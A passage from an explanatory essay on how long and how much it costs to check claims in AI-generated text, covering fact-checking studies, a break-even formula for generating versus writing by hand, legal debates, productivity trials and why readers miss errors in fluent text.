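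Each judgement took about three minutes and cost $2.50, so a claim cost $7.50 with three annotators. The table applies these averages to longer texts. The last row is for the 300-claim report from the earlier arithmetic, on the assumption that its claims are no harder to check than the ones in the collection.

| | One checker | Three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| One claim | 3 minutes, $2.50 | 9 minutes, $7.50 |
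| Central claims of an average answer (2.8) | 9 minutes, $7 | 26 minutes, $21 |
| All claims of an average answer (11.3) | 34 minutes, $28 | 1 hour 42 minutes, $85 |
| A report with 300 claims | 15 hours, $750 | 45 hours, $2,250 |

The figures in *Factcheck-Bench* imply a similar checking time. Its answers contain 7.2 claims on average, so 15 to 30 minutes per answer is about two to four minutes per claim.

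Three minutes is probably too low for someone who starts with only the text. Software had already split the answers into claims, written the search queries and collected the pages, an average of 9.4 per claim. Annotators went through the pages in order and stopped as soon as they could decide. If they reached the end of the list, they had about 19 seconds per page. But they had to rate the importance of each claim and copy out the deciding passage, and a reader checking for their own benefit could skip both.

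Of the claims that annotators could judge true or false, 21 percent were false. This isn't an estimate of how often today's best models are wrong, because older models wrote the answers and the questions were about rumours.

Each error would cost more to find if the model were more accurate. Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 to check each claim, or about $59 for every false claim they identified. If only 1 percent of the claims had been false, they would have paid $750 for each false one.

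### Checking against a supplied reference

Checking is much faster when the checker is given the right source. For *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) hired freelancers with fact-checking experience to check short biographies written by language models. Software had split each biography into about 21 facts, and the freelancers had the Wikipedia pages of everyone who shared the person's name. They took three to five minutes per biography, or 9 to 14 seconds per fact, and earned $2 per biography, or about 10 cents per fact.

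*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports a similar speed. Two annotators took 10 to 20 seconds per item to check the actions and claims of AI research agents against saved copies of the web pages the agents had used.

Checking a claim on the open web took three minutes, 13 to 21 times as long as checking one from the biographies. The search accounts for only part of this difference, because a fact such as a date of birth is usually easier to check than a claim about tax law or radiation. Checking can also be slow when the document is supplied. Seo and colleagues had the document for every statement, but the 344 examples that software flagged as doubtful still took about four minutes each, and pairs of annotators initially agreed on only 52 percent of them.

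The freelancers also checked only whether Wikipedia supported each fact, not whether the fact was true. Even on this narrower question, two freelancers who checked the same biographies agreed on only 74 to 85 percent of the facts, depending on which model had written the biographies.

Chiang and Lee also show how a biography can pass this kind of check and still be false. A model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia had pages on two Dick Hanleys, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. Each date matched one of these pages, and every fact in the biography was correct when checked on its own. To catch the error, the checker has to notice that the text describes a single person and check every fact against the same page.

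### Claims that need a specialist

Technical reports are much more expensive to check, and even experts can reach the wrong verdict. Huang and colleagues asked PhD students to check reports that AI research tools had written on questions from the students' own fields. A single difficult claim could take hours because the evidence was scattered over several papers. Experts spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims, or at least 25 minutes per claim on average, including three later rounds of reviewing disputed verdicts. At the recruited experts' average pay of $30 an hour, that is about $13 per claim.

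To measure the experts' accuracy, the researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the others. They had planted errors in 120 of these. Working alone, the experts judged 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the planted errors. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84 percent. The experts' accuracy rose to 90.9 percent after they had reviewed verdicts and evidence from three successive AI agents.

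The hidden claims make errors seem more common than they are in real reports, but they show that a specialist's approval is weak evidence that a difficult claim is correct. In a pilot study, Huang and colleagues also found that checkers lost concentration over long sessions and did worse when a report was slightly outside their specialty. For example, a checker who worked on training language models by trial and error was slower and less accurate on a report about connecting the models to search.

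### Checking by machine

A language model can also do the checking, but it may be least accurate on the claims that matter most. Niwa and colleagues gave six models the claims from their collection together with the relevant pages. All six judged central claims less accurately than supplementary ones, by 4 to 12 percentage points, and the gap was statistically significant for three of them. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was right on 77 percent of supplementary claims and 67 percent of central ones. Both groups had nearly the same mix of true, false and undecided claims, so the mix doesn't explain the gap. The gap is hard to see in an overall score because there are about two and a half times as many supplementary claims as central ones.

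Four smaller models also did much worse when they could see the answer that a claim came from. One of them, LLM-jp-4, accepted 54 percent of the claims when given only the claim and the deciding passage. It accepted 93 percent when also given the question and the full answer, despite instructions not to treat the answer as evidence. Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were much less affected.

Picking out a good source is harder than reading one, for software as for people, and the models' scores differed more when they had to do it. Given the deciding passage, all six scored within 0.08 of one another on a scale from 0 to 1. The range grew to 0.25 when they had to choose among up to ten pages.

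An automated check is cheap, but it usually costs several times as much as generating the text. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write news-style articles, then checked them with an AI agent (a model that runs its own web searches). On average, an article cost 1.45 cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check, 12.4 times as much.

| Model that wrote the article | Generating (cents) | Checking (cents) | Ratio |
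|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |

The ratio mostly reflects the price of the writing model. Checking an article cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote it, while the price of generating one varied more than thirtyfold. A high ratio therefore doesn't mean that an article was especially hard to check.

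Web searches made up nearly two thirds of the checking cost, which works out to between four and five searches per article at 2.5 cents each. The articles were deliberately false, so the agent may have needed more or fewer searches than it would for an honest explanation with a few mistakes. The checking cost doesn't include the time a person would spend reading the agent's findings.

The eighteen-cent check is inexpensive, even at twelve times the cost of writing, but its four or five searches can't cover many separate claims. The more thorough agent in *DeepFact*, which searches for and questions several documents for each claim, cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1 at December 2025 prices. It was right on 83 percent of the specialist claims with GPT-4.1 and 87 percent with the newer GPT-5. With GPT-4.1, checking a report of 300 such claims would cost about $350, and about 50 of the verdicts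 would be wrong.

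## When checking costs more than writing

Checking a generated text almost always takes more work than generating it, even when software does the checking. But someone deciding whether to use a model usually compares checking its draft with writing the text by hand. Writing by hand can take hours, and checking may take more or less time than that.

It is easy to confuse comparing checking time with generation time and comparing it with the time needed to write by hand. If a model writes a report in ten seconds and a person takes three hours to check it, checking takes about a thousand times as long as generating. But if writing the report by hand would take four hours, using the model still saves about an hour.

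### Checking while researching

A person who writes from sources does much of the checking along the way. Suppose somebody is writing a short guide to ambulances in Japan and opens Ibaraki Prefecture's explanation of its hospital charge. They learn that the ambulance is free, that the hospital still charges some patients, and that a scraped knee can lead to a bill. The writer then has a source for all three claims before writing them down.

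With a generated draft, this work comes afterwards and is less convenient, because the checker has to start from each sentence and look for a page that confirms or refutes it. If the sentence is false, there may be no such page. Someone writing from sources rarely has this problem, because they have no reason to write a claim that none of their sources makes.

The advantage disappears if the writer works from memory, since that text needs checking too. It also shrinks if the writer has already read the sources and only wants a model to turn their notes into prose. They can compare the draft with pages they know, which may take seconds per claim instead of minutes.

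### The break-even point

Suppose a text has *n* claims, each takes *t* minutes to check, a share *e* of them are false, and each false one takes *f* minutes to repair. Writing the text by hand would take *W* minutes. Generating it saves time if

*n* × *t* + *n* × *e* × *f* < *W*

Suppose a text of 60 claims would take four hours to write by hand. Checking an AI-generated version at three minutes per claim takes three hours. If 10 percent of the claims are false and each false one takes ten minutes to fix, repairs add another hour. The total is four hours, the same as writing the text by hand.

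Dividing by *n* gives *t* + *e* × *f* < *W*/*n*, where *W*/*n* is the writing time per claim. So if writing time grows in proportion to the number of claims, the length of the text doesn't affect whether generation saves time. In this example, writing takes four minutes per claim and repairs average one minute per claim, so generation saves time only if checking takes less than three minutes per claim.

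The table varies the checking time for the same 60 claims. The times for the expert and the novice are illustrative.

| Time to check one claim | Total with 10% false | Total with 1% false |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds (source already at hand) | 1 hour 12 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1 minute (expert) | 2 hours | 1 hour 6 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 4 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 6 minutes (novice) | 7 hours | 6 hours 6 minutes |

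A more accurate model saves the same 54 minutes in every row because it reduces only the time spent on repairs. Even if the model never made a mistake, someone who takes three minutes to check each explanation would still spend three hours checking, unless they knew the model was perfect.

A novice takes longer to check a draft, but would also take longer to write the text. If writing it took them eight hours, a generated draft would save them an hour even with the slow checking. An expert who could write the text in two hours would save nothing at the 10 percent error rate. The comparison depends on whether knowing the subject speeds up checking more than it speeds up writing. It probably does for familiar facts, which an expert can confirm at a glance, but it may not for difficult technical claims, which took even PhD students at least 25 minutes each to check.

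The repair time *f* varies a lot. Replacing a wrong date takes seconds, but if the rest of the text depends on a false claim, the writer may have to start again. Repair time isn't negligible even with the newest models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Models can miss that standard for reasons other than factual mistakes, so the result doesn't give a value for *e*.

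The formula makes generation look better than it is by leaving out the time spent on prompting and on looking for omissions, and by assuming that the checker finds every error. On the other hand, it treats the human-written draft as finished, although people make mistakes too. If an editor would check the text whoever wrote it, the editor's time should be counted for both drafts.

### When every reader checks

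If the author publishes the 60-claim text unchecked, every reader who wants to rely on all of it has to spend three hours checking it. A hundred such readers would spend 300 hours. Even two would spend six hours between them, more than the four the author would have needed to check and repair the text.

Most readers need only a claim or two, which reduces the time each of them spends checking but not necessarily the total. A thousand readers who each check one claim for three minutes spend 50 hours between them. Many will check the same claim, and unless they publish what they find, their work doesn't help the next reader.

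An author who only counts their own time has no reason to prevent this, because readers spend the time instead. A check by the author saves readers time only if they can see that it happened, for example from a published list of the deciding passages.

### The verification-value paradox

Lawyers are less free to pass the work on, because they answer for what they file in court. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that any efficiency lawyers gain from AI brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. Net value, in the definition quoted by the legal news site Above the Law, is the efficiency gain, such as savings in time and salaries, minus the cost of checking the output for accuracy, completeness and relevance.

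Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, calls the paradox a hypothesis in the commentary *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*. The reasoning is that as lawyers trust AI more, its mistakes harm their clients more, and checking becomes more important. Yuvaraj also cites a study in which AI tools made for law firms produced false or inaccurate information 17 to 33 percent of the time.

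A lot depends on what "correspondingly" means. If a firm generates ten documents instead of one, the writing time it saves and the checking time it adds both grow tenfold. If a document would take four hours to write but an AI draft takes three hours to check and repair, the firm saves one hour on one document and ten hours on ten. The saving disappears only if checking a document already took about as long as writing it, or if each document takes longer to check as the firm relies more on AI. Higher stakes could make checking take longer, but finding out whether they do would require timing lawyers at work.

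A practitioner makes much the same complaint in *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, published in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw. The practitioner objects that no time-and-motion data support the argument, and that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos and expert reports. They argue that a decent first draft, of "say 60% quality", still saves meaningful time. They add that general-purpose chatbots are the wrong tool for legal research, that people also misstate cases, and that legal AI products are improving quickly.

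The point about junior colleagues seems right. If a junior would otherwise write the memo, a senior lawyer has to check it either way, so much of the checking time isn't extra. The comparison then depends on how long each memo takes to check and how many errors it contains.

A lawyer with more than thirty years in practice replied in the comments that this difference is large. Someone checking an invented case will never find it, and may need a long time to be sure it doesn't exist. Cases taken from a textbook don't cause this problem. *Factcheck-Bench* gives the reply some support, since false claims there needed extra searching more often than true ones.

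How much this matters depends on the error rate. Suppose a true claim takes three minutes to check and a false one takes twenty. If 10 percent of 60 claims are false, checking and repairs take 5 hours 42 minutes instead of four hours, and writing by hand is clearly faster. If 1 percent are false, the total rises by only ten minutes, to 3 hours 16 minutes.

So the dispute depends partly on whether the technology is improving as quickly as the practitioner believes. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) finds no consistent fall in the rate of legal citation hallucinations across eight generations of ChatGPT, and finds that courts are receiving more filings, with more citations in each. But the practitioner had already called it negligent to use ChatGPT for legal research, and results for ChatGPT are weak evidence about specialised tools. The commenter replies that many lawyers use ChatGPT anyway.

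A lawyer could safely check less if they knew where their tool tends to fail. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's guidance on generative AI, permits less verification when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. A lawyer who can't run such a test has to check everything or accept a significant risk. Past experience with the tool is only a rough guide, because its performance can change even when its name stays the same.

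The paradox is therefore most convincing for legal research that ends up in court, where lawyers have to check every citation and an invented case is expensive. It is much less convincing for legal work in general, and even the commenter who defends it limits it to "certain situations".

### When skipping the check is rational

The break-even formula assumes that anyone who uses a generated draft checks all of it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, instead let a worker choose whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort *s*, from 0 to 1, to put into checking the result. If the worker finds an error, they do the task again by hand. The net benefit of checking, which the paper calls the verification surplus, is

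(1 − *a*) × [(*b* + *l*) × *w* − *C*] × *D* − *s*

Here *a* is the probability that the AI gets the task right, and *w* is the probability that the worker does. The worker gains *b* from a correct result and loses *l* from a wrong one, so correcting a wrong result is worth *b* + *l*. Doing the task by hand costs *C*, and *D* is the probability that the check finds an error if there is one. The final *s* is the cost of the effort.

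In the paper's example, *w* is 0.75 and *b* + *l* is 14. For a worker whose manual cost is 2.5, finding an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. The worker finds it with probability *D* = 1 − 1/(1 + 2*αs*), where *α* is the worker's checking ability and *s* is their effort. At full effort (*s* = 1), a worker with an ability of 1 finds two thirds of the errors.

For a very small effort, *D* is about 2*αs*, so the first bit of checking is worthwhile only if (1 − *a*) × 8 × 2*α* is greater than 1. Each further bit of effort finds fewer errors than the first, so if the first bit isn't worthwhile, no amount of checking is. When the AI is right 65 percent of the time, checking is worthwhile for anyone with an ability above about 0.18. A person at that threshold finds roughly a quarter of the errors at full effort. When the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the same formula gives a threshold of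 1.25. The example only allows abilities up to 1, so none of its workers would check the more accurate AI.

A better model can therefore lead a rational worker to stop checking, and the results can still improve. With the 65 percent AI, the best checker in the example would find about 58 percent of the AI's errors and get a correct result 80 percent of the time. With the 95 percent AI, the same worker checks nothing and is right 95 percent of the time. But the worker then misses the errors in the other 5 percent, most of which they could have found by checking.

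For other workers, a better AI makes the results worse. Consider someone who does the task quickly by hand, with 1 unit of effort, but can find almost none of the AI's errors. Handing the task to an AI that is right 65 percent of the time would lower their chance of success by 10 percentage points, an expected loss equivalent to 1.4 units, and save only 1. So they do it by hand and are right 75 percent of the time. If the AI improves to 70 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.7, so they hand over the task without checking, and the result is right 70 percent of the time instead of 75.

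This worker has made no mistake, but their employer may lose out. In the example, a correct result is worth 26 more than a wrong one to the employer and 14 more to the worker, and the employer bears only 30 percent of the cost of the worker's effort. The employer therefore loses 1.3 from the five-point fall in accuracy and gains only 0.3 from the effort saved.

Raising the stakes can get workers to check again. With the 95 percent AI, a worker whose ability is 0.5 would start checking once *b* + *l* rose from 14 to above 30. Something like this seems to happen in law. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), lawyers keep checking generated briefs because skipping the check exposes them to court sanctions and malpractice claims. An employer who can observe checking could also pay for it directly. In the paper's example, a reward of 0.2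 per unit of effort lowers the two thresholds from 0.18 and 1.25 to about 0.14 and 1.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also show how to estimate the quantities in their model from real data, using one clinician who diagnosed 38 patients with and without AI. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. Working alone, the clinician was right on 17 cases and the AI on 14. With the AI, the clinician was right on 15 and took about a third less time. In their model's terms, the clinician found only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. The differences are two or three cases and could be due to chance. The paper presents the results as an illustration, not a test of the model.

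The AI's accuracy here is the share of whole texts it gets right, not the share of claims. If errors are independent, a model must average no more than about one mistake in 1,170 claims for 95 percent of its 60-claim texts to be flawless. A reader who is told that a model is "99 percent accurate" per claim, but takes the figure to apply to whole texts, will stop checking too early.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar argument to the whole economy. Automating a task quickly gets cheaper as computing improves, but checking depends on human time and experience. Firms can therefore afford to automate a growing range of work that they can't afford to check, and competition pushes them to use the results anyway. They add that automating junior jobs removes the training that would have produced future expert checkers.

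This argument is theoretical, and it depends on human checking remaining slow and necessary. Part of it is that chatbots caught on early because people can verify their output in seconds. That may be true of a suggested birthday message, but one person would need about half an hour to check an average answer in the Japanese collection. Chatbots probably caught on for factual questions partly because users didn't check the answers.

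### Measured times

Experiments can time the whole job, including whatever checking people choose to do. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and brief reports. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 percent, and graders rated the results 18 percent higher. But the participants decided how much to check, and a false detail probably had few consequences for them, so the result doesn't show that a fully checked text would also have been faster to produce.

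In a trial from February to June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The programmers had expected AI to speed them up.

That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. In the raw results (METR, 2026), returning programmers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI and new ones took 4 percent less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

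*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR considers even these figures unreliable. The trial randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, but many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The true time saving was therefore probably larger than the measured one.

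METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task and varying the model. Participants tried to speed up a program that trains a model. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show how much time AI saves overall. The task is also unusually easy to check, because anyone can time the program.

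There are signs that checking has become the bottleneck in companies, where colleagues usually review new code before it goes into use. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared software output at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, programmers wrote 30 percent more lines of code and submitted 23 percent more changes for review. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and more often ended in a request for revisions. The number of completed work items didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent.

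MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a similar gap, found by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. Developers using AI raised their coding activity by up to 180 percent but released only 30 percent more software. Review could explain the gap, but so could the planning, testing and coordination that people still have to do.

A programmer can run code to see whether it works, whereas a false sentence in an explanation of ambulance fees causes no visible failure. But companies usually require someone to review code before they use it, and most explanations have no such requirement. If firms skipped code review, their output figures would presumably look better for a while.

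### Where checking is cheap

Some answers are much quicker to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,633 by dividing it by each prime number in turn takes 24 divisions, ending with 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. This is also a counterexample to Brandolini's law, because a wrong answer is just as quick to refute.

Some errors in prose are also quick to catch. A library catalogue search quickly exposes an invented dissertation, but an invented court case can take much longer to expose, as the commenter on Slaw complained. The time needed depends largely on whether there is a complete and accessible list to search. According to *Who Checks the Citations?*, public legal databases often lack the official page numbers that lawyers cite, which limits automated checking too.

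A computer can check an entire mathematical argument if somebody writes it in a formal language such as Lean, where every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take 197 days to read at one line per second without a break. The next day, the Lean community and the community around Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

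KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reports that they used four criteria the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the code has to compile, it has to prove exactly that statement, and the proof has to be valid. Computers can check everything except the meaning of the statement. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the definition in Mathlib, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit the proof.

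Two independently written programs checked the full proof quickly. One accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and the other took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The faster program comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, provided that the standard axioms of set theory are consistent. These checks let readers accept the proof without trusting Alpöge or Claude or redoing their work.

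Most explanations can't be checked this way. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a similar check for law, in which a language model suggests an answer and a formal checker accepts or rejects it. But it acknowledges that most statements mathematicians want to settle can be proved or disproved, whereas legal questions often have competing interpretations. The claim that ambulances in Japan normally charge a fee has the same problem. Before a computer could check it, someone would have to decide what "normally" means and whether a hospital charge counts as an ambulance fee.

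A proof checker can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but somebody would still have to find out whether the premises are true, such as whether hospitals in Matsusaka collect ¥7,700. Lean, a proof checker, also rejects a proof that lacks a necessary step, but an explanation can leave out the hospital charge and still read well.

Even with the Riemann proof, people will have to check the explanations. KIberblick noted on November 22 that nobody yet understood the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities are looking forward to mathematicians explaining its new ideas. Those explanations will be in prose, and Lean can't check whether they describe the proof correctly.

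## Why readers miss errors in fluent text

People miss many errors even in text they are supposed to be checking. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review the drafts. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). The messages were about medicine, so unfamiliarity with the subject can't be the whole explanation.

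Researchers use the term overreliance for accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Some overreliance occurs because people reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the time. The rest comes from how people read, search and pay attention, which psychologists studied long before chatbots. Karen Feigh's essay, which the Kansas Press Association republished from The Conversation, connects several of their findings to AI.

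### Easy reading and belief

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to believe a sentence that is easy to read. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, some in clearly visible blue or red and others in fainter colours such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the clearly visible statements true more often. *Processing of veracity cues* adds that, whether or not the statements were correct, the students judged the faint ones true at about the rate expected by chance and the clear ones above that rate.

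The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement has a larger effect, 0.49 standard deviations in a meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010). Letter colour is also a crude stand-in for good prose. But a chatbot writes "ambulances are free" as smoothly as "there is normally a fee", so if smooth writing makes readers more willing to believe a text, it makes them more willing to believe its errors too.

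An experiment with chatbot answers suggests that readers can tell little from the text alone. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one question and one answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answers contained large errors. One recommended watering a snake plant every day and keeping it in direct sunlight, and another gave a starting dose five times too high.

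People looked at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, then rated the answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 55 percent of the time.

Most of the screenshots also showed a confidence level for the chatbot, such as "high confidence" or "30%", which Warren and colleagues assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. Among people who saw one, high confidence raised the average rating from 3.62 to 3.77. Correct answers were rated higher than incorrect ones by almost exactly the same amount. Some screenshots had icons for sources instead, but no design differed significantly from the others in how accurate people thought the answer was.

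People rated the medical answers lower than the others. This caution about the subject was reasonable, but there was no sign that it helped them tell the right dose from the wrong one. They also did not do noticeably better on the physics question, although anyone who remembers that force equals mass times acceleration could have checked it in their head.

The participants were judging somebody else's conversation and had nothing to lose. A person whose own plant is dying would presumably take more care, and could look the answer up. But people have to decide whether to look an answer up by reading it, and the experiment shows roughly how they judge answers that way.

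### Rare errors

Airport screeners and radiologists also spend most of their time looking at things that turn out to be fine. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied this with a laboratory version of baggage screening. People missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which had cancer. Radiologists missed a much larger share of the cancers during routine screening than when reading the set. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports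 that airport screeners show the effect too, that drivers notice fewer hazards when hazards are rare, and that attempts to reduce the effect have often failed.

People who rarely see a target may miss it because they become readier to answer that there isn't one. They may also answer too fast, and searchers who get a chance to correct their last answer can catch some of their mistakes. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested a third explanation, that searchers' minds wander. They had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, and after a quarter of the displays asked whether they had been thinking about something else. One display in ten contained a T for some people, and half did for others. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference in missed targets between the two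 groups.

In the pilot study for *DeepFact*, specialists who checked AI-written reports lost concentration over long sessions, which would be familiar to anyone who has proofread a long document.

The comparison with reading is loose, because anyone who looks straight at a T can tell it from an L, but recognising a false sentence takes some knowledge of the subject. The findings probably apply fairly directly to readers who have that knowledge, since they could recognise an error if they were paying attention, but attention alone isn't enough for other readers.

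Suppose the miss rates from the baggage experiment applied to a text of 1,000 claims. If 10 percent of the claims were false, the reader would miss 16 of the 100 errors. If 1 percent were false, the reader would miss 3 of the 10. With a more accurate model, the reader would therefore miss a larger share of the errors, but fewer errors would remain in the text.

People also seem to adjust to how common each kind of target is. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players look for 78 illegal items. Their detection rate was 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent for items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. By analogy, someone who has learned to look for invented references might still overlook a law that changed last month.

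### No obvious place to stop

In the experiment with Ts and Ls, each display had 16 letters, so a careful searcher could look at all of them and know when to stop. Even so, people who rarely saw a T gave up sooner on displays without one.

Checking an explanation has no clear end point. A reader who has confirmed a claim on one website can look for a second, in case the first is wrong or out of date, and then wonder what the text has left out. Even after noticing a mistake, people are less likely to fix it if fixing it takes more work, according to research that Feigh cites.

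Checking is also discouraging because it lacks the visible progress of writing, and it may take an afternoon to find that nothing was wrong. So people tend to stop when they run out of time or patience, or when they find something that agrees with them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites one study in which people failed to fact-check results that confirmed what they already believed, and another in which they became anchored to the first source they found.

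### When the system is usually right

Feigh also says that when an automated system usually performs well, checking it starts to feel pointless, and people may gradually become less vigilant. A study of automated decision-making systems found this pattern nearly two decades ago.

Chatbots are now accurate enough that people can quickly lose the habit of checking them. In OpenAI's own test, 5.8 percent of GPT-5.2's answers with web search had a major error. At that rate, somebody who thoroughly checked ten answers would have a 55 percent chance of finding no major errors. They could easily conclude that checking was a waste of time, and for many everyday questions they might be right. But their next question may be on a more obscure topic, where the model is less reliable, and the habit of not checking will carry over.

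Another study described in Feigh's essay found that people tend to regard an AI system as either capable or incapable. A chatbot can be excellent at explaining photosynthesis and still be wrong about a small town's parking rules, and someone who considers it capable won't expect that error.

Catching an error may restore some of a reader's caution. In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, people's trust in a chatbot fell by 1.4 points on a five-point scale when they learned that its answer was wrong, and rose by about half a point when they learned that it was right. Trust fell further if the wrong answer had come with high confidence.

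In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) found a weaker reaction in everyday use. They surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with chatbots. Forty-nine percent said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20 percent reported a slight loss and 31 percent a significant loss.

These results don't necessarily conflict. Warren and colleagues asked people about a single answer from an unfamiliar chatbot, seconds after they learned it was wrong, whereas a regular user can weigh one bad answer against many good ones. Unchanged trust can also mean that the person never trusted the chatbot much, as some respondents said of themselves. One said they trusted it completely when a wrong answer was acceptable, but only 70 to 80 percent when the answer had to be correct. That policy seems sensible if they can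 tell beforehand which answers have to be correct.

### What people say and what they do

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Thirty-nine said they never checked its answers and 14 said they always did. The other 947 said they checked some of the time, which could mean anything from one answer in fifty to 49 in fifty.

They most often checked by searching online, looking at the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had said about the topic. More than half checked to make sure of something for their own use, and about as many did so before passing it on. On average, they neither agreed nor disagreed that they check answers only if the information seems obviously false. Anyone who checks only in that case will miss the errors that read well.

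About 45 percent of the people surveyed were "quite" or "extremely" confident that they could evaluate a chatbot's accuracy, and only 5 percent were not confident at all. Yet in the experiment, which recruited from the same survey panel a month later, people gave right and wrong answers almost the same rating. Nineteen percent of survey respondents said they had received no inaccurate answers in the previous 30 days. Some of them were probably right, but others may have received errors without noticing them.

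Checking appears much rarer in other surveys. Ryser and colleagues cite one by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and one by EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked it. Both findings can be consistent with the American survey, since a person who checks occasionally also relies on a lot of unchecked output.

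Recording what readers do avoids having to interpret "sometimes". Ouyang and Narechania had 12 undergraduates use nine chatbots, study the answers and evaluate their accuracy. Nobody told them to use the references or where to find them. On every system, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. The students still mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5.

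Twelve students are too few to compare with a national survey, and mouse movements don't capture everything a reader does, so these results don't establish that people say they check and then don't. A student might have read the name of a source without hovering over it, or already known why leaves change colour. The meaning of the rates also depends on whether they are shares of references or of answers. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so clicking on 12 percent of them would mean opening about one source per answer. That could be a reasonable spot check, though it would leave most of the claims unchecked.

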